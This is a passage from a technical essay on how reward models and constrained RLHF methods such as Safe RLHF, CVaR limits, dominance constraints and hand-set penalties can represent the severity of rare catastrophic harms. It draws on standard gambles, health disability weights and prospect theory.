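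That answer could be right if only the immediate deaths count, since the first difference is then four times as large as the second. Extinction looks far worse if the lives of future generations count as well, and most participants judged the second difference greater when they were told that survivors would have an extremely good future. People can therefore rate the same event very differently depending on which consequences the question brings to mind. A developer who wants raters to count or ignore future generations has to say so in the instructions.

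Answers given in money are also limited by what people have. A household with $50,000 might offer all of it to prevent one death in the family, and could offer no more to prevent a million deaths. Economists partly avoid this limit by asking what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, which makes probability part of the question.

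## Measuring severity through choices under risk

The standard gamble, a method from decision analysis, also uses probability but not money. It measures how bad an outcome is by finding the highest risk of it that a person would accept to avoid a milder one.

Give a good answer a value of 1 and an ordinary bad answer a value of 0. The rater chooses between the bad answer for certain and a gamble, which leads to a catastrophe with probability p and to the good answer otherwise. If the catastrophe has the value V, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × V on average. A rater who is indifferent between the two options values the gamble at 0, so

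V = −(1 − p)/p.

If the rater is indifferent at a risk p of 1 in 10, the catastrophe has a value of −9. At 1 in a million, it has a value of −999,999. The gap between the good answer and the catastrophe is 1/p, so a tenfold error in p causes a tenfold error in the gap. A rater who says 1 in 100,000 but would accept only 1 in a million gives the catastrophe a value of −99,999 instead of −999,999.

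The values 1 and 0 are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale gives to the freezing and boiling points of water. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that, under expected utility theory, two cardinal scales for the same preferences can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Choices between lotteries therefore determine the ratios of the gaps between outcomes' values. The rater's p is also the break-even probability, so an agent could use it directly.

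A developer can offer raters the gamble at a particular risk and record whether they take it, so raters don't have to name a probability. One consistent rater who refuses the gamble at a risk of 1 in 1,000 has placed the catastrophe at least 999 units below the bad answer. Direct comparisons between the catastrophe and a bad answer would require about 10^434 unanimous raters to establish roughly the same thing. If p lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in a billion, and each question halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, three choices locate p to within a factor of ten and seven to within about 15%.

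Gambles avoid saturation because the huge gap is multiplied by a small probability, which reduces it to an ordinary size. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and are indifferent to the gamble when the risk of catastrophe is one in a million. They would take the gamble 62% of the time at half that risk and 27% of the time at twice that risk. Both frequencies are easy to measure, even though the catastrophe is a million units below the good answer.

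The good and bad answers also have to be the same in every gamble, or the results for different prompts won't share a unit. For example, if a tidy answer about a kettle is always scored 1 and an untidy one 0, a gas release and a wrong dose of medicine can be measured on the same scale.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

People also reveal how they weigh risks when they make decisions at work. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack before knowing whether the patient is having one. Treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack has a loss of c, and failing to treat one who is has a loss of 1 − c. Laidlaw and Russell show that any set of losses for the four combinations of decision and diagnosis reduces to this one number, as long as correct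 decisions are better than mistaken ones. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so c is the doctor's break-even probability, like the plant agent's.

An observer who knows the probability in each case can therefore infer c. If a doctor treats every patient whose probability is 8% or more and sends home everyone at 7% or less, c lies between 7% and 8%. But if the doctor always knows the diagnosis, every value of c between 0 and 1 predicts the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in that case no algorithm can estimate c reliably, however many decisions it uses.

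Their Theorem 4.2 says how many decisions are enough when there is uncertainty. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in c, δ the acceptable chance of a larger error, and d the density of cases near the threshold (p_c in the paper). The required number of decisions is

log(2/δ) / (d × ε).

If the cases cover all probabilities evenly, d is 1, and estimating c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 369 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

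An estimate with an error of 0.01 would be useless for a catastrophe, where c might be one in a million. Estimating that c to within half its value would take about 7.4 million evenly distributed cases. A developer could instead use only cases with a risk between 0 and 1 in 100,000, which would raise the density to 100,000 and cut the number of cases needed to 74. But the developer would need to know the risk in every case to similar precision, and engineers seldom know whether a shutdown carries a risk of one in a million or one in 100,000. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows these probabilities, and acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice.

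Unlike methods that infer magnitudes from raters' mistakes, this one works even if the doctor never makes a mistake, because the doctor's threshold reveals c. The threshold can also reveal c when the doctor makes systematic mistakes, such as considering only blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which facts the doctor uses, and the resulting decision rules meet a mild condition, this takes no more decisions than it would with a doctor who makes no mistakes. Otherwise, the method needs further assumptions and many more decisions.

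Laidlaw and Russell prefer observing decisions to asking questions, because people may judge a risk differently when they read about it than when they have experienced it. But hardly anyone has experienced catastrophic risks.

### Gambles in practice

A limited search of arXiv found no language-model reward model trained on people's choices between gambles. The closest work, by Mazeika and colleagues, used lotteries to study language models' own preferences.

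To fit a reward model to such choices, the network would have to score each outcome separately, and the training code would then average the scores, weighted by probability. Learning would still be slow for unlikely catastrophes, because the slope of the loss with respect to the catastrophe's score contains the factor p, the catastrophe's probability. If p is one in a million and the score starts at −10, a training step of size 1 would lower the score by about 0.0000002, so reaching −999,999 would take trillions of steps. A developer could avoid this slowness by having the network predict the logarithm of the break-even probability.

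In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) tested whether answers to standard gambles predict people's other decisions. They asked 15 members of their laboratory eight questions each. Every question offered a guaranteed sum, from €10 to €2,000, or a gamble that paid either €5,000 or nothing. Participants stated the chance of winning €5,000 that would make the two options equally attractive. Each person's answers yielded a utility curve for money.

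The same people said what they would do in a five-step game. At most points, they could take a guaranteed payment, give it up for a one-in-three chance of reaching a better-paid level, or take double the payment with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level. Lazzati and Metelli calculated how far each person's choices fell short of the best strategy under several utility curves.

| Utility curve | Average shortfall |
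|---|---|
| Every euro counts equally | 28% |
| The participant's own answers to the gambles | 22% |
| One square-root curve for everyone | 13% |

The square-root curve fitted better than the person's own answers for 12 of the 15 participants. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't easily carry their attitude toward a single gamble over to a sequence of decisions, and that the square-root curve may happen to suit this simple game. The questions involved only gains, and someone who valued every euro equally would never have had to name a chance below 1 in 500, so the study provides little evidence about catastrophes. But an AI agent also makes decisions in sequence, so the weak match between participants' answers and their decisions is a reason for caution.

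### How health researchers anchored a scale

The closest working precedent is the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. It uses disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to death. Ten years in a state with a weight of 0.2 count as the loss of two years of life.

To find the weights, Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Respondents read short descriptions of two people and chose the healthier one. The researchers fitted 379,492 of these choices with probit regression, which amounts to Thurstone's model, to get a score for each of 220 health states. Like a reward model's scores, these had no natural zero, and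 they didn't show how any state compared with death.

A second kind of question supplied the missing anchor. In one version of the online survey, questions about 30 of the states compared two public health programmes. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015), which reused the survey, describes the question. One programme saved 1,000 people from an illness that causes rapid death, and the other saved between 1,500 and 10,000 people from a lifelong but non-fatal illness. Respondents chose the programme they thought had produced the greater health benefit. If they are evenly split when the second programme prevents 5,000 cases, one death counts as much as five cases, and the illness has a weight of 0.2. A standard gamble would give an illness the same weight if people would accept up to a 1 in 5 risk of death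 to avoid it.

Salomon and colleagues then converted the weights from the second question to log-odds, fitted a straight line relating them to the comparison scores, and used the line to convert all 220 scores into weights. This conversion changes the relative sizes of the gaps between conditions. Mild, moderate and severe loss of distance vision received weights of 0.004, 0.033 and 0.191. The two steps are nearly equal in log-odds, at 2.1 and 1.9, but the second adds more than five times as much disability as the first. A reward model that used the unconverted comparison scores would treat the two steps as about the same size. This supports the suspicion that people compare harms by their ratio, but Salomon and colleagues chose log-odds because of earlier research, so their data don't test that idea independently.

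The comparisons gave consistent results. Each survey's scores correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled scores, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. But the household surveys left out the second question, so Salomon and colleagues could not say whether people in different countries make the same trade-offs between death and illness.

Haagsma and colleagues put both kinds of question to people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The comparisons again worked well, but the second question, which provided the anchor, did not. Raising the number of prevented cases from 1,500 to 10,000 should have made the second programme far more popular, but its share of choices rose by only 12 percentage points among less educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. The severity of the illness made little difference either. This resembles scope insensitivity, but Haagsma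 and colleagues point out that many people answering at random would produce the same pattern. Respondents to the original online survey had volunteered out of interest, and 93% had higher education, while only about a quarter of the European sample had a high level of education.

Haagsma and colleagues therefore abandoned their own anchor and fitted their comparison scores to the 2010 weights. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* also took its anchor from the global study, using the 2013 version. These weights are still used, for example in *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which draws on the 2021 version.

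The choice of anchor can greatly change the weights of mild conditions. *Establishing disability weights for congenital pediatric surgical conditions* applied two anchors to the same comparisons, made by 78 participants in Kenya. One anchor came from the participants' own answers about how many years of life they would give up for full health, and the other came from the global study. The weight for undescended testes was 0.317 with the first anchor and 0.115 with the second. For hydrocephalus, a dangerous build-up of fluid in the brain, the weights were 0.607 and 0.587.

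The numbers in the anchoring question also cover a narrow range, corresponding to weights between 0.1 and 0.67. Of the 220 weights, 58 are below 0.05, where an even split would require more than 20,000 cases, so those weights depend on extrapolating the fitted line.

The global study still produces very large ratios, because it multiplies the weights by numbers of people and years. Suppose a gas release kills 1,000 people who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of 40,000 years. A cut with a weight of 0.005 that takes a month to heal is a loss of about 0.0004 years. The release is then almost 100 million times as bad as the cut, although nobody in the survey had to consider a ratio above ten. A developer could estimate how bad a catastrophe is in the same way, by asking people about harm to one person and counting the people affected. This assumes that a thousand deaths are a thousand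 times as bad as one.

### Answers about very small risks

A standard gamble for a catastrophe asks people to compare risks such as one in a million and one in 100,000, which they do poorly. Laidlaw and Russell assume that decision-makers maximise expected utility, and mention prospect theory as an alternative. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people facing losses treat a small probability p roughly as if it were p^0.69. One in a million would then feel like about 1 in 14,000. A rater who considers a catastrophe a million times as bad as an ordinary bad answer would accept only about a 1 in 500 million risk of it to avoid that answer, and a developer who assumed expected utility would conclude that the catastrophe was 500 million times as bad. Tversky and Kahneman used no probabilities below 1%, so the distortion at one in a million could be quite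 different.

Other people treat a tiny risk as no risk. If a rater ignores every risk below 1 in 10,000, the measured gap between the good answer and any catastrophe can't exceed 10,000.

The wording of the question also affects people's choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman described an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and another had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described as 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 78% chose the gamble. Under expected utility, the first majority's choice implies that 600 deaths are more than 1.5 times as bad as 400, and the second majority's choice implies that they are less than 1.5 times as bad.

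Some people refuse to trade, however small the probability of the catastrophe. Baron and Spranca (1997) call the values behind such refusals protected values. Taken literally, a refusal means that the catastrophe is infinitely bad. If the developer drops these raters, the sample contains only people willing to trade. If the developer records their answer as the smallest risk in the survey, the severity assigned to their answers depends on how small a risk the survey included.

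Even raters who accept some risk of catastrophe may disagree by several orders of magnitude, so the method of averaging matters. Suppose three raters would accept risks of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million. Averaging the risks gives a gap of about 30,000 between the good answer and the catastrophe. Averaging the gaps gives about 34 million, and averaging their logarithms gives one million. The raters' choices don't determine which average is right, because that depends on how much influence the most and least cautious raters should have.

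### Chains of gambles

A developer can avoid questions about tiny probabilities by going through intermediate harms. Suppose a rater at the chemical plant would accept a 1 in 100 risk of a minor injury to avoid a lost day, with a successful restart as the outcome if all goes well. The rater would also accept a 1 in 100 risk of a death to avoid a certain minor injury, and a 1 in 100 risk of a large gas release to avoid one certain death. Each answer makes the gap between a successful restart and the harm 100 times as large as the one before, so the gap for the release is

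1 / (p1 × p2 × p3) = 1,000,000.

Three questions replace the 455,000 small steps that a ladder of ordinary comparisons would need. In *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation* (1999), Carthy, Chilton and colleagues used a similar chain of questions to value the prevention of road deaths. They asked people to put a price on a non-fatal injury, then used a gamble to compare that injury with death.

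The errors multiply too. If the rater's answer is twice the right probability at each of the three links, the release appears eight times too mild. With six links of 1 in 10, the same error at each link makes it appear 64 times too mild. Independent errors partly cancel, so if each link is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, the whole chain is typically off by a factor of about 3.3 with three links and 5.5 with six. More raters would reduce these random errors, but not a bias that all the raters share.

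Chaining also barely reduces the distortion that Tversky and Kahneman measured. By their formula, a rater for whom each harm is 100 times as bad as the last would accept a risk of about 1 in 776 at each link. The release would then be rated 470 million times as bad as a lost day, almost the same error as with a single gamble. The chain's advantage is that people find a risk of 1 in 776 easier to think about than 1 in 500 million.

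A developer can check a chain of gambles by offering the rater a gamble that skips a link. A rater who accepts a 1 in 100 risk at each of the first two links should also accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to avoid a lost day. In *The Measurement of Patients' Values in Medicine* (1982), Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues ran this kind of check with patients and found that the value of a health state depended on which outcomes the gamble used.

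## Scoring harm separately from preference

Prices, grades and gambles are all meant to put a tidy answer and a gas release on one scale. A developer can try to avoid needing that scale by scoring harm with a separate model and limiting how much harm the policy may cause. The developer would then decide how much harm to tolerate instead of how many lost days a release is worth. Whether this helps depends on what the harm score measures.

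### A cost with a zero point

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to language models. Raters labelled each reply safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

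The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the labels train a cost model, C, which should give higher scores to more harmful replies. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(C_worse − C_safer) − log σ(s_worse × C_worse) − log σ(s_safer × C_safer),

where s is +1 for a reply labelled unsafe and −1 for a reply labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and the costs of safe replies below it. Dai and colleagues interpret them as comparisons with an imaginary reply that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0.

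Unlike ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, these costs have a fixed zero that separates safe replies from unsafe ones, so adding 100 to every cost would make safe replies count as unsafe. But a zero doesn't provide a unit for measuring how much worse one harm is than another. And as with unanimous picks, if the labels were the only data, any reply that every rater called unsafe would have an infinite cost, whether it insulted one person or helped to start a pandemic.

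Dai and colleagues added a penalty on squared costs, with a weight of 0.01 in the last two of their three training rounds. Suppose every pair contained one plainly harmful reply and one plainly safe one, and the model could assign any cost to each. The loss would then be lowest with a cost of about 3.4 for the harmful reply and −3.4 for the safe one, however severe the harm.

### A limit on the average

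Dai and colleagues first aimed to maximise expected reward while keeping the cost of every reply at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee a limit on every reply, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

A multiplier, λ, combines the two scores. The policy maximises the average of R − λ × C, and training keeps adjusting the multiplier by the rule

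log(new λ) = log(old λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit).

The multiplier λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy meets it. If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, one update raises λ by about 8%.

After three rounds, the share of harmful replies on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters found the resulting model more helpful than the starting one. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was small and had almost no safety training, and every harmful reply counts equally in the percentages. These results are good evidence that the method makes common harms rarer.

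The multiplier λ sets how much helpfulness the policy gives up to avoid harm, but it depends on how common harm is. If the average harm score stays 1 below the limit, 100 updates lower λ from 1 to about 0.2. The policy would then give up only a fifth as much helpfulness to avoid lethal advice, even though that advice would be just as deadly.

### How the limit trades one harm for another

Suppose a policy can answer every prompt in one of three ways, and its average cost may not exceed −3.

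| Reply | Helpfulness | Learned cost | Largest share the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | −4 | All replies |
| Rude | 1 | 2 | 1 in 6 |
| Lethal advice | 3 | 12 | 1 in 16 |

A policy that is rude in one reply out of six and otherwise safe has an average helpfulness of 0.167, while one that gives lethal advice in one reply out of 16 has an average of 0.188. If we ignore the KL penalty, the best policy within the limit therefore gives lethal advice to one user in 16.

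On the learned scale, lethal advice is only 2.7 times as far above a safe reply as rudeness is. If the true ratio is a million, lethal advice should have a cost of about 6 million. The same limit would then allow lethal advice once in 6 million replies, and the best policy would give rude replies instead.

Later versions have mostly changed how training applies the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a version that requires high confidence that the average cost meets the limit. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes. Neither change corrects a cost score that is too low. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that the true cost lies between −C_max and C_max and that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Even if C_max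 were a million, unanimous choices wouldn't show that any reply had a cost that high.

### What severity labels leave open

Raters can also record how severe a harm is. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), from which Huo and colleagues took their harm ratings, labels 265,000 question-and-answer pairs by 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. People can deal with a minor harm themselves. A moderate harm can include a person's death and requires a government or professional response. A severe harm affects groups and requires national or international resources. Examples include a leak of millions of personal records and the release of a virus that causes a global pandemic.

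These labels give an order but no ratios. Suppose an agent must choose between a minor harm that is sure to happen and a gamble that causes a severe harm with probability p and otherwise no harm. If no harm counts as 0, the break-even value of p is the value of the minor harm divided by the value of the severe one.

| Values of minor, moderate and severe harm | Break-even probability of severe harm |
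|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 33% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 1% |
| 1, 1,000, 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

All three rows are consistent with the labels. Even if a developer took the ratios from another source, one number would still have to represent both the data leak and the pandemic.

Ji and colleagues also compared their cost model's scores with safety grades from human annotators. The costs rose as the grades got worse, and a cost of zero fell on the boundary between the safe and unsafe grades. This suggests that a cost model can learn to rank ordinary harms by severity even though its training comparisons don't include severity.

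A separate classifier trained on the severity labels caught 64% of the severe replies and wrongly flagged 2.65% of the rest. If only one reply in 10,000 were severe, a classifier with these error rates would raise about 400 false alarms for every severe reply it caught.

### Training a score on the order of severity

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained directly on severity. The model takes a set of safety rules as input along with the conversation, so a developer can change the rules without retraining it. For each category of harm, a language model listed kinds of violation, sorted them by severity, and wrote a series of guidelines. The first guideline banned only the worst kind, the second banned the worst two, and so on. A conversation that breaks even the most lenient guideline should be among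 the most serious.

Language models don't always write such guidelines correctly, so the researchers tested each pair. They kept a pair only if they could be confident that the stricter guideline flagged more than 95% of the conversations that the lenient one flagged. The reward model then learned to score the same conversation as safer under the lenient guideline, using a Bradley–Terry loss with a margin. (The printed formula has the two guidelines the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

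The table shows how often each model picked the safer option in a pair. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | BeaverTails pairs | Safe RLHF pairs | WildGuardMix pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model | 60.5% | 64.2% | 59.8% |
| Trained without the added guidelines and categories | 58.3% | 66.1% | 57.4% |
| Full method | 78.2% | 76.3% | 64.8% |

Training on severity clearly helps, although the full model still gets more than a fifth of the pairs wrong. The same procedure produced the training and test pairs for BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim the results would hold for pairs made another way. When they inspected 100 pairs of guidelines by hand, 85 had the intended order.

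The reward used to train the policy is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score between 0 and 1. If helpfulness is positive, the product can't fall below zero, which limits how much a catastrophe can count. Suppose a developer scored outcomes this way, with a safe option worth 4 and a risky one worth 5 if it succeeds. If a catastrophe brings the product down to 0, the risky option has the higher expected score whenever the probability of catastrophe is below 20%, however many people would die.

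In one set of experiments, Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies for five sets of rules. For every set, training with their reward model led to the best combined score but a lower safety score than training with the original Llama model as the judge. Under the rules for an Arab publisher, the policy trained with their reward model scored 0.77 for safety and 4.75 for helpfulness, compared with 0.92 and 3.80 for the one trained with the Llama judge. Jiang and colleagues think the Llama judge made the policy too cautious. That may be right for ordinary content rules, but the judgement depends on how the combined score weighs harm against helpfulness.

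### Asking why a rater rejected an option

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) collected the rater's reason along with each choice in a car-racing game. A person drove in a learned simulator, sometimes off the road on purpose, and then compared pairs of clips from those drives. If only one clip was safe, the reward model's target win rate for that clip was 100%. If both were safe, the target for the preferred clip was 75%.

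A gap of 1.1 meets the 75% target for ordinary comparisons, but no finite gap meets the 100% target for safety comparisons, so how much more safety counts than speed depends partly on when training stops. Early in training, when the model predicts 50% for every pair, the gradient on the gap is twice as large for a safety comparison as for an ordinary one.

With 500 comparisons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than when the reward model learned from preferences alone. It also drove more slowly round corners and scored significantly lower in the game than the best version without reasons. Giving a reason lengthened each comparison only slightly, from about 7.4 seconds to 7.9. Changing 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe barely affected the time on the grass, but the method failed once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

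A version for several dangers lets the developer rank them, for example crashes above potholes and potholes above grass. Each reason has its own target win rate between 50% and 100%, and each pair uses the target for its most serious reason. This puts the developer's view of severity into the training data, but win rates are poorly suited to expressing large ratios. To make a crash count 1,000 times as much as an ordinary preference with a 75% target, the crash's target would have to be about 10^−477 below 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic would round that to exactly 1, which makes the reward gap infinite.

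### Limiting the worst cases

When harm scores are averaged, many safe replies can offset one disastrous reply. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that limiting the average score is inadequate for rare catastrophes, and propose controlling the whole distribution of scores instead.

One way to do this is to limit the average harm of the worst replies. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which in RLHF is the average reward of the worst fraction α of a policy's replies. CVaR is calculated over the range of replies a policy produces, while the low quantile used by Siththaranjan and colleagues is calculated over the range of possible scores for one reply.

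Suppose that, with the costs from the earlier example, the worst 1% of replies are all rude, with a cost of 2. If the developer limits the average cost of that 1% to 3, lethal advice with a cost of 12 can replace up to a tenth of them, or one reply in 1,000 overall, which is much stricter than one in 16. If lethal advice had a cost of 6 million, the same limit would allow it only once in about 600 million replies. A tail limit gives the worst replies more weight, but it still depends on the learned cost.

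Chittepu and colleagues start from a stricter condition, first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that, for any level of cost, the trained policy exceeds that level no more often than the starting model does. The condition depends only on the order of the costs, so it would work even if the cost model greatly understated a catastrophe, as long as the catastrophe still ranked as the worst outcome. But it only keeps catastrophes from becoming more common. If the starting model gives lethal advice once in 1,000 replies, the trained policy may do so just as often.

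Dominance is hard to enforce in training, so Chittepu and colleagues use a substitute. They line up the two models' costs from lowest to highest, add up the amounts by which the policy's costs are lower, ignoring places where they are higher, and require the total to reach a target. If the target is 1, lowering the cost of half the replies by 2 is enough, even if the worst 1% become worse. They acknowledge that the total alone doesn't prove dominance. A developer can give more weight to the highest costs, but the method then resembles a limit on CVaR and again needs correct ratios.

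The method reportedly produces less harmful replies than Safe RLHF, including on a separate benchmark, and remains competitive on helpfulness. But it estimates harm from sampled replies, so it can miss a catastrophe too rare to appear in the sample.

### A detector, a ratio or a threshold

A developer can also ignore degrees of harm. If a gas release gets a harm score of 1 and everything else gets 0, the average score is the probability of a release. The developer can then limit the average without deciding how many times worse one harm is than another. This only requires a detector that recognises releases and a threshold for how often they may happen.

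| Design | What the developer needs | Effect of scoring a catastrophe far too mildly |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | Ratios between harms and a threshold | The policy may trade small harms for catastrophes |
| Limit on the worst 1% | Ratios among the worst harms and a threshold | The same, but at a lower frequency |
| Strict dominance over the starting model | The order of harms | None, if the order is right |
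| Cap on the probability of catastrophe | A detector and a threshold | None, because the design doesn't use the score |
| Fixed penalty for each catastrophe | A detector and a ratio | None, because the penalty replaces the score |

A threshold still implies a ratio, and that ratio can change with the circumstances. Suppose the plant agent may cause at most one release per million shutdowns, and the risk from an early restart is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in 100 across shutdowns. To save the most days within that limit, the agent restarts early only when the risk is below about 1 in 7,100. It therefore acts as if the drop in value from a successful early restart to a release were about 7,100 times as large as the gain from restarting early.

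At a safer plant, where the risks range from 0 to 1 in 1,000, the same threshold stops the agent at about 1 in 22,000. Low-risk shutdowns are more common there, so they use up the allowance sooner. The agent treats a release as about three times as bad, although the gas is just as deadly. A threshold suits a developer who has to meet a fixed safety standard, but one who wants the agent to consistently weigh lives against lost production needs a ratio.

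### Penalties set by hand

The developer can choose a penalty, such as −1,000,000 for a gas release, instead of learning the ratio. Engineers and the public can then see the number and argue about it. The developer can base the penalty on expected deaths or disability weights, which a rater comparing two replies may never see. Later training on politeness can't shrink the penalty the way it shrank the score gaps in Puri and Prakash's experiment. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a related change to Safe RLHF, with a fixed penalty for breaking the limit.

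Dai and colleagues found some evidence against fixed penalties. They subtracted the learned cost from the reward with seven different weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more overemphasized harmlessness, weights of 0.5 or less overemphasized helpfulness, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. But each weight applied to every harm, so increasing it raised the penalty for rudeness as well as for lethal advice. They didn't test a large penalty reserved for catastrophes.

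Such a penalty requires a very accurate detector. Suppose the agent gains 1 for an early restart and loses 1,000,000 for a release. If the detector wrongly reports a release after one harmless restart in 10,000, the agent loses an average of 100 per restart from false alarms alone, so it will always wait. The false-alarm rate must be below one in a million for restarting to be worthwhile. At the 2.65% rate of Ji and colleagues' classifier, the average loss would be 26,500.

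Missed catastrophes cause the opposite problem, because training can reward a policy for causing harms that go undetected. A gas sensor in a simulated plant might be accurate enough, but a text classifier that has to predict whether a reply could eventually kill someone is much less likely to be.

The developer may also choose the wrong number, and nothing in training would correct it. A penalty set by a small team might reflect fewer people's values than a reward model fitted to thousands of raters. Even a well-chosen penalty has no more effect than a small one if the training code normalises away the difference in size.

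A developer could combine the approaches by using learned costs for ordinary harms and hand-set penalties for a short list of catastrophes that sensors or simulators can detect reliably. Dai and colleagues also recommend running checks before and after the model generates text. A check that blocks a dangerous reply or action needs a detector but no ratio between harms, and a false alarm blocks one reply instead of adding a penalty of 1,000,000.
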